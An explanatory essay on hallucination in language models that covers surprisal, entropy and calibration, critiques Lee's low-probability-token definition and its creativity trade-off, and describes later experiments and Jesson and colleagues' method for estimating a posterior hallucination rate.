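# Hallucination as low-probability text: the probabilistic and information-theoretic account of false statements by language models

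## Token probability, surprisal and entropy

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that have no support in a document the user has given them. Researchers call this hallucination. Examples include a reference to an article that does not exist and a summary that contradicts its source. One explanation is that a model hallucinates when it produces low-probability tokens (words or parts of words), and that it does so because it is trained to predict text and must always output something. The researcher Minhyeok Lee has turned this explanation into a formal definition. Testing the explanation requires some probability and information theory, as well as care with the word "hallucination", whose meaning has changed more than once.

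### What the word has meant

In computing, "hallucination" first had a favourable sense. Baker and Kanade used it in 2000, in work on computer vision, for inventing new pixels to sharpen a coarse image. According to Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in the literature review *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, Andrej Karpathy extended the term to text in 2015, in a blog post about a neural network that generated non-existent web addresses. In machine translation, Koehn and Knowles complained in 2017 of output that read well but had nothing to do with the input. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, count their remark among the early descriptions of hallucination. Researchers on automatic summarisation used the term in a similar way, for summaries inconsistent with their source documents. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022),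 in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, drew these uses together by defining hallucinated text as "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

That definition fits chatbots poorly, because a user who asks for a date supplies no source. Maleki and colleagues collected 333 definitions from fourteen databases and found hardly any outside computer science before the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Afterwards the word spread to medicine, law and other fields, and came to mean falsehood about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes the same change, from text unsupported by the input to text that is not factual. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts from "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", a description that does not mention a source. Researchers still do not agree on a definition. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues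 audited 103 papers and found that only 44 define the term. They also counted 31 different frameworks for it.

The terms faithfulness and factuality separate the older sense of hallucination from the newer one. Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied source, and factuality is agreement with the world. Ji and colleagues adopt this distinction, and later surveys such as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sort hallucinations by it. If an article reports that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contradicts its source. Ji and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination. They call an addition extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. One of their examples is a summary of an article on COVID-19 vaccines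 which adds that China has already started clinical trials. Such an addition is unfaithful but may well be true. A summary can also be faithful but false if it copies an error from the article. To cover both senses, hallucination can be defined as output that states something false or unsupported by the given source.

### How a model assigns probability to a text

In the technical sense a language model is a probability distribution over texts. No one could store a separate number for every possible text, so in practice a model supplies something smaller, the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. The chain rule of probability connects the two. For a text of *n* tokens,

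$$p(y_1 \dots y_n) = p(\text{EOS} \mid y_1 \dots y_n)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

where EOS is a special symbol that marks the end of the text. The first token has some probability, the second has a probability given the first, and so on to the end, and the product of all these is the sequence probability. If the text answers a question, the question stands in front as part of what every factor depends on.

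This left-to-right form is called the autoregressive factorisation. It involves no approximation, and *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) notes that one can write every language model this way. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines the probability of the end symbol as the probability that the text is exactly the string so far, divided by the probability that the text begins with that string. Without the end symbol, the probabilities of all texts of any given length would sum to one, and the model would define a different distribution for every length.

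The next-token probabilities come from a neural network. Given the context, the network computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

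The softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, because *e* to any power is greater than zero, as *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) points out. Every string of tokens, including false sentences, therefore has some chance of appearing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concludes that any such model hallucinates with positive probability. This result is weak by itself, since the probability could be negligibly small. The probabilities also have to sum to one, so no probability can be left unassigned to represent ignorance. An answer such as "I don't know" is another sequence of tokens that competes with the rest for probability.

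### Choosing the tokens

Decoding turns a model's probability distributions over tokens into text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step, so the same model and context always produce the same text. Jurafsky and Martin say that practitioners avoid it with large language models because the results are generic and often repetitive.

Greedy choice can also miss the most probable complete text. Suppose an answer can begin with "The", at 0.6, or "In", at 0.4, and that the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "The" but 0.9 after "In". Greedy choice picks "The" and ends with a sequence probability of 0.18, while starting with "In" would have given 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts. At each step it extends all of them by every possible token and keeps only the most probable few. In this example, a beam of two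 finds the more probable answer. The method suits machine translation, where the input tightly constrains the output.

Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* pictures the words laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each covering a length equal to its probability. A random number between 0 and 1 then selects the word at that point on the line. In the four-word example, "all" covers the line up to 0.44 and "the" runs from there to 0.77, so a draw of 0.6 produces "the". A real vocabulary contains many rare tokens whose small probabilities add up, so plain sampling picks an odd one often enough to spoil sentences. Most systems adjust the distribution first, either with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens it or by removing the least probable tokens.

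### Surprisal and entropy: the bridge and the capital

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$s(y_t) = -\log_2 p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit of surprisal is the bit. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, a token with probability one half has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Pretraining, the main phase of training, adjusts the network to lower its average surprisal over a huge body of existing text. This average is called the cross-entropy loss, and it depends only on the probabilities the network gave to the tokens that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin remark that such training cannot enforce that generated text is true.

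Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, each weighted by its own probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose someone asks a model what year a little-known bridge opened, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 to four candidate years. Someone else asks for the capital of a well-known country, and the model assigns 0.98 to the right city. For simplicity, each answer is a single token and the remaining 0.02 goes to one wrong city.

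| | Bridge | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| Surprisal of the likeliest answer | 1.74 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Surprisal of the least likely answer | 2.32 bits | 5.64 bits |
| Entropy | 1.97 bits | 0.14 bits |

The entropy of the bridge distribution is close to 2 bits, the maximum for four options. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same uncertainty, which here is about 3.9.

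Entropy describes the whole distribution, while surprisal describes a single token drawn from it, so one can be high when the other is low. The capital question has low entropy, but one sample in fifty gives the wrong city, with a surprisal of 5.64 bits. The bridge question has high entropy, but no answer is especially surprising. The true year may be one of those with probability 0.2, in which case two false years are more probable than the true one.

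Surprisal and entropy are calculated over tokens, not meanings. If a model can answer "1931" or "It opened in 1931", its probability is split between the two wordings, which raises the entropy even though both state the same fact. Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping answers by meaning before the calculation.

### Calibration

A token probability measures how likely a text is to continue in a certain way. Whether one can also read it as the chance that an answer is right depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives probability *q*, a fraction *q* turn out to be correct:

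$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{probability} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* treats calibration as a natural requirement for any system that outputs probabilities, because it lets users read those probabilities as accurate measures of confidence.

Calibration does not make answers correct. On a thousand questions like the one about the bridge, each with the same four probabilities, a perfectly calibrated model gets about 300 right with greedy choice. Sampling does slightly worse, with an expected 26 per cent right (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2²), because it often draws the less likely years. With either method, the model gives a false year at least seven times in ten, unless it abstains, that is, declines to answer.

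Jurafsky and Martin write that large language models are not well calibrated and can use very certain language, such as "definitely", when they are wrong. The training stages that follow pretraining may be partly responsible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* describes them as lowering the rate of hallucination but making models somewhat less calibrated.

### Why every long text is improbable

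A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each at most 1, so it tends to shrink as the text gets longer. If every token has probability 0.9, which makes the text very predictable, a fifty-token text has a probability of 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about 0.005. At five hundred tokens, the probability is around 10⁻²³. The calculation is the same whether the text is true or false. Even short, ordinary sentences can have low probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin calculate a probability of 0.000031 for "I want English food" using a simple model built from queries to a restaurant information system.

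Numbers this small soon exceed what a computer can represent, so practitioners add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text:

$$\log p(y_1 \dots y_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

Counting the end symbol adds one more term. In base 2, the log-likelihood is the total surprisal with the sign reversed, so the fifty-token text has a log-likelihood of −7.6 bits. A longer text still has a lower log-likelihood, so to compare texts of different lengths one divides the total surprisal by the number of tokens, which gives the average surprisal. For the predictable text, this is 0.15 bits per token, whether the text has fifty tokens or five hundred. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, is 2 raised to the average surprisal.

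Which of two texts counts as less probable can depend on whether the measure is sequence probability or average surprisal per token. A three-token answer with each token at probability 0.5 has a sequence probability of 0.125, about 24 times that of the fifty-token text, but its average surprisal is 1 bit per token, more than six times that of the longer text.

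## The definition of hallucination as low-probability tokens

Minhyeok Lee's *A Mathematical Investigation of Hallucination and Creativity in GPT Models*, published in the journal *Mathematics* in 2023, defines hallucination using the probability of single tokens, not that of a whole text. (GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer, is the family of models behind ChatGPT.) The paper is theoretical. Lee derives results from a set of assumptions and leaves experiments for later. Lee assumes throughout that training has already minimised the model's loss, to rule out poor training as a cause of the hallucinations.

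A GPT model has to output some token even when no token has a high probability. That token then becomes part of the context for the next token, so one poor choice can lead to another.

### Four conditions

Under Definition 1, a GPT model hallucinates when it produces "contextually implausible, inconsistent with the real world, low-probability tokens" that depart from what one would expect given the context and the true distribution of text. Lee presumably means that a hallucinated token must meet all four conditions, but the proofs rely mostly on low probability, as if low-probability tokens also met the other three.

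Most people use "hallucination" for falsehoods that sound right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* uses the phrase "false but plausible-sounding text", and several of the definitions that Maleki and colleagues collected call the output plausible, fluent or confident. For example, a wrong year is a plausible answer to the question of when a bridge opened. If Definition 1 requires implausibility, it leaves out the standard case. Implausible text can also be highly probable. Language models sometimes repeat themselves until the text loses its meaning, and Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026) describe this failure as low-quality tokens having high probability.

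A true sentence can contain a low-probability token, such as "unsurprisingly" in "The capital of France is, unsurprisingly, Paris". A model's most probable answer can also be false, as with the bridge question.

Definition 1 also applies both probability and truth to individual tokens, although only statements can be true or false. A token such as "1931" has a probability, but it has no truth value on its own. If the bridge opened in 1932, the token makes "The bridge opened in 1931" false and "The bridge did not open in 1931" true.

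Divergence from the true distribution is harder to interpret. For a single token, it can hardly mean anything other than low probability under that distribution, and the definition then needs a cut-off, which Lee does not give. Of the later definitions, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* includes a probability threshold, and *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (2024) counts a response as a hallucination if it falls outside the likely set of the true mechanism behind the data.

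### Near-ties and forced selection

Lee's argument starts with contexts that do not settle what should come next. Assumption 6 says that in such a context the highest probability, $p_{\max}$, is only slightly above the others. With a small constant δ,

$$p_{\max} - p_i \le \delta \quad \text{for every candidate token } i$$

Four candidates with probabilities 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 satisfy the inequality with δ = 0.02. The inequality makes most sense for a shortlist of serious candidates. Over a whole vocabulary, where most tokens have almost no probability, it would reduce to the condition that the top token's probability is at most about δ.

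According to Proposition 4, the model must then select the token with the highest probability, even if its lead is narrow. Lee infers that the selected token may be implausible in its context and therefore a hallucination.

This example seems to conflict with the definition of a hallucination as a low-probability token, because the hallucinated token, at 0.26, is the most probable one available. The definition covers it only if "low" means below a fixed threshold, rather than low compared with the other tokens. But any threshold above 0.26 would also classify a word chosen from four equally likely synonyms as a hallucination, since each would have a probability of at most 0.25.

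The proof is also unclear about decoding. Lee writes that the model samples from its distribution and, in the next sentence, that it has to take the most probable token, which is true only of greedy decoding. Under sampling, the token with probability 0.24 comes up almost as often as the one with 0.26, and the model does not have to choose the more probable one. Lee adds that the model may select a token slightly less probable than the optimal one, which greedy decoding never does. If "optimal" means correct instead, the argument also needs the premise that only one of the candidates is correct, which Assumption 6 does not include.

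A near-tie can occur because the request is ambiguous or because the model lacks the answer to a clear request, such as "What year did the bridge open?" The definition does not separate these two causes either. An article in Communications of the ACM notes that ambiguous prompts can make hallucination more likely but that systems also fail on objective ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a request to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the word contains one D. The prompt includes all the information needed, so more context would not obviously have helped. Lee's Remark 4, which ties the risk of hallucination to the ambiguity of the input, does not cover this case unless ambiguity also includes what the model fails to work out.

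### Low-probability tokens and entropy

Lee next uses entropy to measure the model's uncertainty. In Lemma 1, Lee states that generating low-probability tokens correlates with high entropy. In the proof, Lee argues that because such a token has a small probability, the entropy of the distribution must be high.

That conclusion does not follow. Suppose that one token has probability 0.99 and another 0.01, and that sampling happens to draw the rare one. Its surprisal is 6.6 bits. The entropy, however, weights each surprisal by the token's probability:

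$$H = 0.99 \times 0.0145 + 0.01 \times 6.64 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

The rare token contributes little to the distribution's entropy because its probability is low. The entropy is close to zero, and drawing the rare token does not raise it, because entropy depends only on the probabilities before the draw.

High entropy does not imply an error either. If a model can continue a sentence with four equally good paraphrases, each with probability 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits and every choice is correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) says that high entropy is harmful when the model lacks knowledge but desirable when many continuations are valid, a difference that Lee's measure does not capture because it is the same in both cases.

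A weaker version of Lemma 1 does hold. Under plain sampling, the expected surprisal of the next token in a given context equals the entropy of the distribution in that context. Over many contexts, the covariance of surprisal and entropy therefore equals the variance of the entropy, so the two correlate positively unless the entropy never varies. This means that a model will, on average, produce more surprising tokens where it is more uncertain. But this holds for sampling from any distribution, including one over good paraphrases, regardless of whether the sampled text is true.

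Lee introduces hallucination through Assumption 7, which says that it occurs when the model generates a low-probability token and then uses it as input for the next prediction. An autoregressive model uses every token it generates this way, so the assumption amounts to saying that a low-probability token is a hallucination. A model might write a 500-token passage by sampling at every step between a token with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, both of them acceptable. It would pick the rarer token five times on average, and the chance of at least one such pick is over 99 per cent. If 0.01 counts as low, nearly every such passage contains a hallucination under this assumption, even if all of the passages are true.

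Assumption 8 makes a similar jump by treating the model's uncertainty, as measured by entropy, as the main driver of hallucinatory tokens. Lemma 2 then concludes that hallucination correlates strongly with entropy, but its proof only restates the assumption. Whether the two correlate is an empirical question, and Lemma 2 provides no evidence that they do.

### From one token to the next

According to Proposition 5, even a well-trained model has a nonzero probability of generating hallucinatory tokens. This is true, but it follows from the softmax alone, without Lee's near-ties, and it does not quantify the risk.

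Other proofs of inevitability have the same weakness. Mohsin and colleagues pair a list of all models with a list of all questions and define the "true" answer to each question as something other than what the corresponding model outputs. Every model then fails at least once, whatever its token probabilities. But because the answers are chosen to make every model fail, the proof shows little about how often models get ordinary questions wrong. Suzuki objects in *Hallucinations are statistically negligible* that innate inevitability "cannot explain practical LLM issues". Explaining those issues requires a hallucination rate, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* derives from how often facts occur in the training data.

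Lee's Theorem 3 concerns the spread of errors. Write $A_t$ for the event that token *t* is hallucinatory and *c* for the context. Lee considers the conditional probability *R* of a hallucinatory token directly after another one. If *R* is high enough, the theorem says, one hallucinatory token makes the next more likely, and the effect can cascade through the text. For the first token to make any difference, *R* has to exceed the probability that the next token would have been hallucinatory anyway:

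$$P(A_{t+1} \mid A_t, c) > P(A_{t+1} \mid c)$$

Yet the proof also relies on Assumption 9, which says that, given the context, hallucination at one position is conditionally independent of hallucination at the other. In symbols,

$$P(A_{t+1} \mid A_t, c) = P(A_{t+1} \mid c)$$

Both lines cannot be true. If *c* means the text before token *t*, the assumption rules out the very reinforcement that the theorem describes.

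On a more charitable reading, *c* already includes token *t*, so the context settles whether that token was hallucinatory, and the independence holds trivially. Reinforcement would then appear as a difference between contexts with and without a false token. That idea is sensible, but it doesn't depend on Assumption 9. What remains of the theorem is close to a definition of reinforcement as one hallucinatory token making another more likely.

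Even with reinforcement, an unbroken run of hallucinatory tokens becomes less likely as it gets longer. In Lee's Proposition 7, the probability of a run is the product of the conditional probabilities along it. If the first token is hallucinatory with probability 0.1 and *R* is always 0.5, a run of five has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.006. This is far higher than the 0.00001 for five independent tokens at 0.1 each, but such a run is still unlikely.

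Lee does not estimate *R* from any model, and later evidence does not clearly favour a gradual cascade. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) compared correct and false answers to the same prompts and found that in 23 of 25 cases the output distributions split abruptly at the first step after the shared starting point.

### Creativity as normalised entropy

The second half of Lee's paper connects hallucination with creativity. Definition 4 measures a model's creativity at a given position as the entropy of the next-token distribution divided by its maximum. For a vocabulary of *N* tokens,

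$$C = \frac{H}{\log_2 N}$$

The measure runs from 0, when one token is certain, to 1, when all tokens are equally likely, so a model that picks tokens completely at random has the highest possible creativity. The scores are odd in less extreme cases too. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is 15.6 bits. The model's creativity is then about 0.13 on the bridge question, where it is guessing among four years, and about 0.009 on the capital question, where it gives the right city a probability of 0.98. Its score is about fourteen times as high on the bridge question because it doesn't know when the bridge opened.

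*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports a consensus that creative responses are both novel and useful. Entropy measures neither directly. *The Creative Frontier of Generative AI* (2023) places hallucination at one extreme, where a model favours novelty over usefulness, and memorised text at the other. On this view, hallucination is an imbalance between the two and does not by itself make a response more creative.

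Lee assumes that hallucination can enhance creativity because it lets the model explore sequences beyond the most probable ones (Assumption 10), and concludes that creativity is higher when hallucination is present (Proposition 8). The proof relies on Lemma 1, and both fail because drawing a rare token does not change the entropy of the distribution it came from.

To describe the supposed trade-off, Lee introduces a parameter α between 0 and 1. A high α puts more weight on avoiding hallucination and a low α puts more weight on creativity. Lee suggests that a storyteller, for example, might want a lower value. The objective is a weighted combination of the two terms:

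$$J(\alpha) = \alpha E + (1-\alpha)\,C$$

Here *E* is the prediction error that Lee associates with hallucination. It is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprisal from using one distribution to predict text that follows another. For a fixed model, *E* and *C* are constants, so *J* is a straight line in α with slope *E* − *C*. If *E* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.2, the line runs from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best α is at one end whether one wants *J* large or small. If *E* and *C* are equal, every α gives the same *J*. In neither case is an intermediate α uniquely best. Putting a minus sign before *C*, so that minimising *J* rewards creativity, changes the slope but not this conclusion.

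Lee sets the derivative to zero, calls the solutions critical points and then notes that the second derivative is always zero, so it cannot identify an optimum. Even if the model is retrained for each α, the objective always has a minimum at one end of the range of α. This is because each possible model gives a straight line, and the lowest value available at each α follows the lower edge of all these lines, which is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards.

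An optimum in the middle requires a separate performance measure, and Lee proposes one, the expected KL divergence between the distribution a task calls for and the one the model supplies. Lee writes of maximising this divergence but must mean minimising it, since it is smallest when the model fits the task best. A best α then exists under mild conditions, because any continuous function on a closed interval has a minimum, but it could be 0 or 1. Lee presents the optimum as a conjecture and leaves its confirmation on real tasks as an open problem.

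### Later work on the trade-off

Jiang and colleagues viewed the mathematics more favourably. Their survey says that Lee substantiates the correlation between hallucination and creativity "through rigorous mathematical analysis". It also offers historical parallels, including Copernicus, whose contemporaries dismissed his sun-centred model of the solar system as an error. His claim seemed improbable but was true, which is a reason to distinguish improbability from falsehood.

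Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already brought the idea to a wider public by defending hallucination as part of what makes GPT models creative. Bown replies in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* that people can be creative without getting all their facts wrong.

*Shakespearean Sparks* (2025), which cites Lee, tested this question experimentally by measuring hallucination and creativity at different layers of four models from Llama, Meta's family of open models. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally produces its output from the last one, but researchers can also read an answer from an earlier layer. The experimenters drew 50 answers to each question. They measured hallucination by the share of wrong answers and creativity by the number of different correct ones, then combined the two with equal weight into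 one score.

Hallucination and creativity both rose with temperature, the setting that flattens the distribution before sampling. Larger models also tended to score higher on both. Each model had a layer with the best combined score, and this layer tended to come early in larger models.

Creativity and hallucination both rise with temperature because sampling becomes more varied, so the result does not show that hallucination helps creativity. Suppose a question has three accepted answers and a model also gives some probability to several wrong ones. With a flatter distribution, 50 draws include more of the accepted answers and more of the wrong ones. Which layer is best depends on the choice to weight hallucination and creativity equally, so it is not the natural optimum that Lee conjectured. Creativity as measured here also requires correct answers, while normalised entropy does not.

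In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three methods of reducing hallucination, broadly expecting each to make models less creative. They applied the methods to models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, using programming problems for all three and story writing for two. They measured divergent creativity by looking for programming techniques absent from human solutions and for variety of wording in stories.

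| Method | How it works | Effect on divergent creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, asks itself checking questions and revises | Mostly up, by as much as 12.5% |
| Decoding by Contrasting Layers | Subtracts an early layer's token scores from those of a later layer | Slightly down in most cases, by as much as 8% |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Adds passages from an outside collection to the prompt | No consistent change |

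The retrieval result is the least informative, because the collection held technical documentation and tutorials that often did not match the story-like programming problems. The other two methods had opposite effects, which is hard to explain if truth and creativity simply trade off against each other. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that contrasting layers removes something useful from the early layers, where they found the strongest correlation with creativity. Neither benchmark measures false statements, so the experiment does not show how much hallucination each method removed.

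In the largest test, *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored imagination and hallucination in the same output. They gave 79 models the same 80 tasks and obtained 6,229 usable responses. They counted novelty as imagination if the task permitted it and as hallucination if it lacked support. For instance, a repair that uses only the tools provided might be imaginative, while a call to a programming function that does not exist is a hallucination. They divided imagination into seven kinds and hallucination into nine, and correlated each pair under three scoring methods, which produced 189 correlations. Of these, 23 remained significant after corrections for multiple tests, shared components and general ability, and 22 of the 23 were negative. On each of the 55 tasks with enough variation to analyse, models that scored higher on imagination hallucinated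 less.

There is only modest evidence for Tang and colleagues' claim that imagination is the antidote to hallucination. The negative correlation they found between the two comes at least partly from their scoring. The strongest correlation, −0.81, is between drawing good analogies and wrongly carrying over features from one side of an analogy to the other, but avoiding that error is part of drawing a good analogy. The overall correlation was also much weaker when humans did the scoring (−0.14) than with automatic scores (−0.41), and adjusting for general ability weakened it from −0.41 to −0.09. There is even less evidence, though, that more imaginative models hallucinate more.

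These results are compatible with those on temperature. Making one model's output more random can produce more new ideas and more mistakes, while models compared at fixed settings can still do better if they are good at inventing within the rules. Lee's single parameter does not distinguish changes within one model from differences between models.

### A narrower hypothesis

One can test part of Lee's argument without accepting Definition 1. When a question has one right answer and a model has to answer it, the model should state something false more often if it divides its probability among several incompatible answers than if it gives nearly all of it to one. This follows directly for a model that has calibrated probabilities over complete answers and picks the most probable one, because its expected error rate is $1 - p_{\max}$. That rate is 70 per cent for questions like the one about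 the bridge and 2 per cent for questions like the one about the capital.

This version still defines hallucination as false or unsupported output and treats spread-out probability as a possible warning sign. It also needs two conditions that Lee leaves out: the alternatives must differ in meaning, since spreading probability across paraphrases is harmless, and the model's probabilities must reflect its real chance of being right. When a model assigns high probability to a falsehood, the warning sign will be absent.

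The hypothesis also places more emphasis on competition among likely tokens than on rare ones. *CrossHallu* (2026) looked for signals of hallucination inside models across languages and subjects. It found that hallucination was more strongly linked to changes in confidence among highly probable tokens than to changes among the least probable ones. Features based on entropy were more informative and stable than counts of token probabilities. The pattern varied between models, and the least probable tokens sometimes mattered, but overall the results fit the near-ties of Assumption 6 better than the low-probability tokens of Assumption 7.

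## Improbable under which distribution?

Whether a token is improbable depends on which probability distribution is used. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but a popular guidebook gives the year as 1931 and most websites have copied it. A user asks a model when the bridge opened and attaches the city's record, which has the right year. The model gives "1931" a probability of 0.4, more than any other year. Without the record, that probability would have been 0.7. "Low likelihood" could then refer to at least four claims. In the table, *x* is the question, *s* the attached source, *y* the answer and *f*\* the true process behind the task, which here is to report the year the bridge opened.

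| "Low likelihood" means | In symbols | Does it apply to "1931"? |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable under the model's own output distribution | $p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x, s)$ is low | No, it is the likeliest answer |
| Improbable under the distribution of the training text | $p_{\text{text}}(y \mid x)$ is low | No, most websites give this year |
| Improbable under the true process behind the task | $p(y \mid x, f^*)$ is low | Yes |
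| No more probable with the source than without it | $p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x, s) \le p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)$ | Yes, it falls from 0.7 to 0.4 |

Lee's definition refers to the true distribution of text, but the proofs use the model's own probabilities. The guidebook's mistake is not improbable under either distribution. Other researchers have based definitions and methods on the true process and on comparing probabilities with and without the source.

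### Likelihood under the true process

*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, by Andrew Jesson, Nicolas Beltran-Velez and colleagues, concerns in-context learning, in which the prompt contains solved examples followed by a new case. One of its prompts shows news snippets labelled Sports, Science, World and Business, then an unlabelled story about British canoeists. Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, answered "Sports" in 18 of 24 tries. The other six answers were "Olympics" (three times), "Athletics", "Entertainment" and "Other", so the hallucination rate was 25 per cent. "Olympics" may describe the story fairly, but it is not one of the labels in use.

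Jesson and colleagues call the hidden rule that generates the answers the latent mechanism, *f*\*. For each question it gives every possible answer a probability. They then define a likely set as any set *A* of answers that together have a probability of at least 1 − ε under the mechanism:

$$P(Y \in A \mid f, x) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

An answer outside the likely set is a hallucination. Many sets satisfy the inequality, so in practice the likely set consists of the most probable answers, with the cut-off at the ε quantile of the log-probability.

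Their example is a linear regression, where the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs plus normally distributed noise. With ε = 0.05, the likely set can run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. If the true line predicts 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this interval is 8.04 to 11.96, so an answer of 12.5 is a hallucination.

A perfect sampler, which draws its answers from the true distribution, still lands outside this interval 5 per cent of the time, just as real data would. For other tasks, its rate can be lower than ε but never higher. Making ε smaller does not solve the problem, because at ε = 0 the likely set for normal noise is the whole number line and no answer is a hallucination. The definition therefore picks out answers that are unusual for the task, and some of these are not errors.

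The true hallucination rate is the probability that the model, having seen the examples *D*, gives an answer outside the likely set of a mechanism *f*:

$$h^*_\epsilon(f, x) = P(Y \notin A(f,x) \mid x, D)$$

For the true rate, *f* is *f*\*, which nobody observes. The posterior hallucination rate instead averages over all possible mechanisms, weighted by how probable the examples make them:

$$h_\epsilon(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[h^*_\epsilon(F, x) \mid D\right]$$

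Suppose the news examples are consistent with two labelling schemes. One, with probability 0.75, labels the canoeing story "Sports", and the other, with probability 0.25, labels it "Olympics". A model that weights the schemes by these probabilities answers "Sports" 75 per cent of the time. Its true hallucination rate is 25 per cent if the "Sports" scheme is the right one and 75 per cent if the "Olympics" scheme is. The posterior rate is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent.

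### Estimating the posterior hallucination rate

A language model gives probabilities for answers, not for mechanisms. To get round this, Jesson and colleagues use Doob's theorem, which implies that an endless supply of examples would reveal the mechanism. A long run of examples generated by the model can then stand in for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Starting from the real examples, have the model generate another question and answer, add the pair to the prompt, and repeat until the prompt reaches a chosen length.
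2. Using this extended prompt, draw a number of answers to the original question and record their log-probabilities. The ε quantile of these is the cut-off.
3. Return to the prompt with only the real examples and draw new answers.
4. Calculate the log-probability of each new answer under the extended prompt. The share that falls below the cut-off is the hallucination rate for this set of generated examples.
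5. Repeat everything with fresh generated examples and average the rates.

Steps 2 to 4 are the paper's Algorithm 2, and Algorithm 1 is the loop around them. If the real examples make the task clear, the extended prompts all imply the same task, and few answers fall below the cut-off. If the task remains ambiguous, the extended prompts imply different tasks, and an answer that fits one prompt is improbable under another.

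The first test used synthetic regression problems, for which the true rate can be calculated. Jesson and colleagues trained a model with an architecture close to Llama 2's on points generated by random neural networks with added noise, then tested it on 200 new functions with ε = 0.05. The true and estimated rates both fell as the number of real examples rose. The estimate was close when there were few examples but too low when there were many. One likely reason is that the model had not learned the true distribution exactly. Another is that the posterior rate is an average over mechanisms, so even a perfect estimate of it would differ from the true rate.

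The second test gave Llama-2-7B six language tasks, with between 2 and 32 examples in the prompt. Since the true mechanism is unknown here, the experimenters compared the estimate with two substitutes. The first was the result of the same procedure with more real examples in place of the generated ones. With ε = 0.05, the estimate followed it closely on all six tasks. The second was the error rate. With ε = 0.75, the estimate matched it on classifying sentiment, subjectivity and news topics, but not on judging whether two medical questions are similar or on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the model did little better than guessing. The paper also covers Google's Gemma-2 9B and describes the estimates of the error rate as accurate for both model families, provided the model can do the task.

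The version that predicts errors raises ε from 0.05, the value in the regression example, to 0.75, which makes the definition of hallucination much stricter. At ε = 0.75 the likely set needs to hold only a quarter of the probability. If the true process gives one label a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, only the likelier label remains in the set, and a perfect sampler hallucinates 30 per cent of the time.

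The estimate also covers only hallucinations caused by a shortage of relevant examples. It excludes those that occur because the model cannot do the task at all. In the paper's example, a model that has never seen calculus answers an integral with "Dua Lipa".

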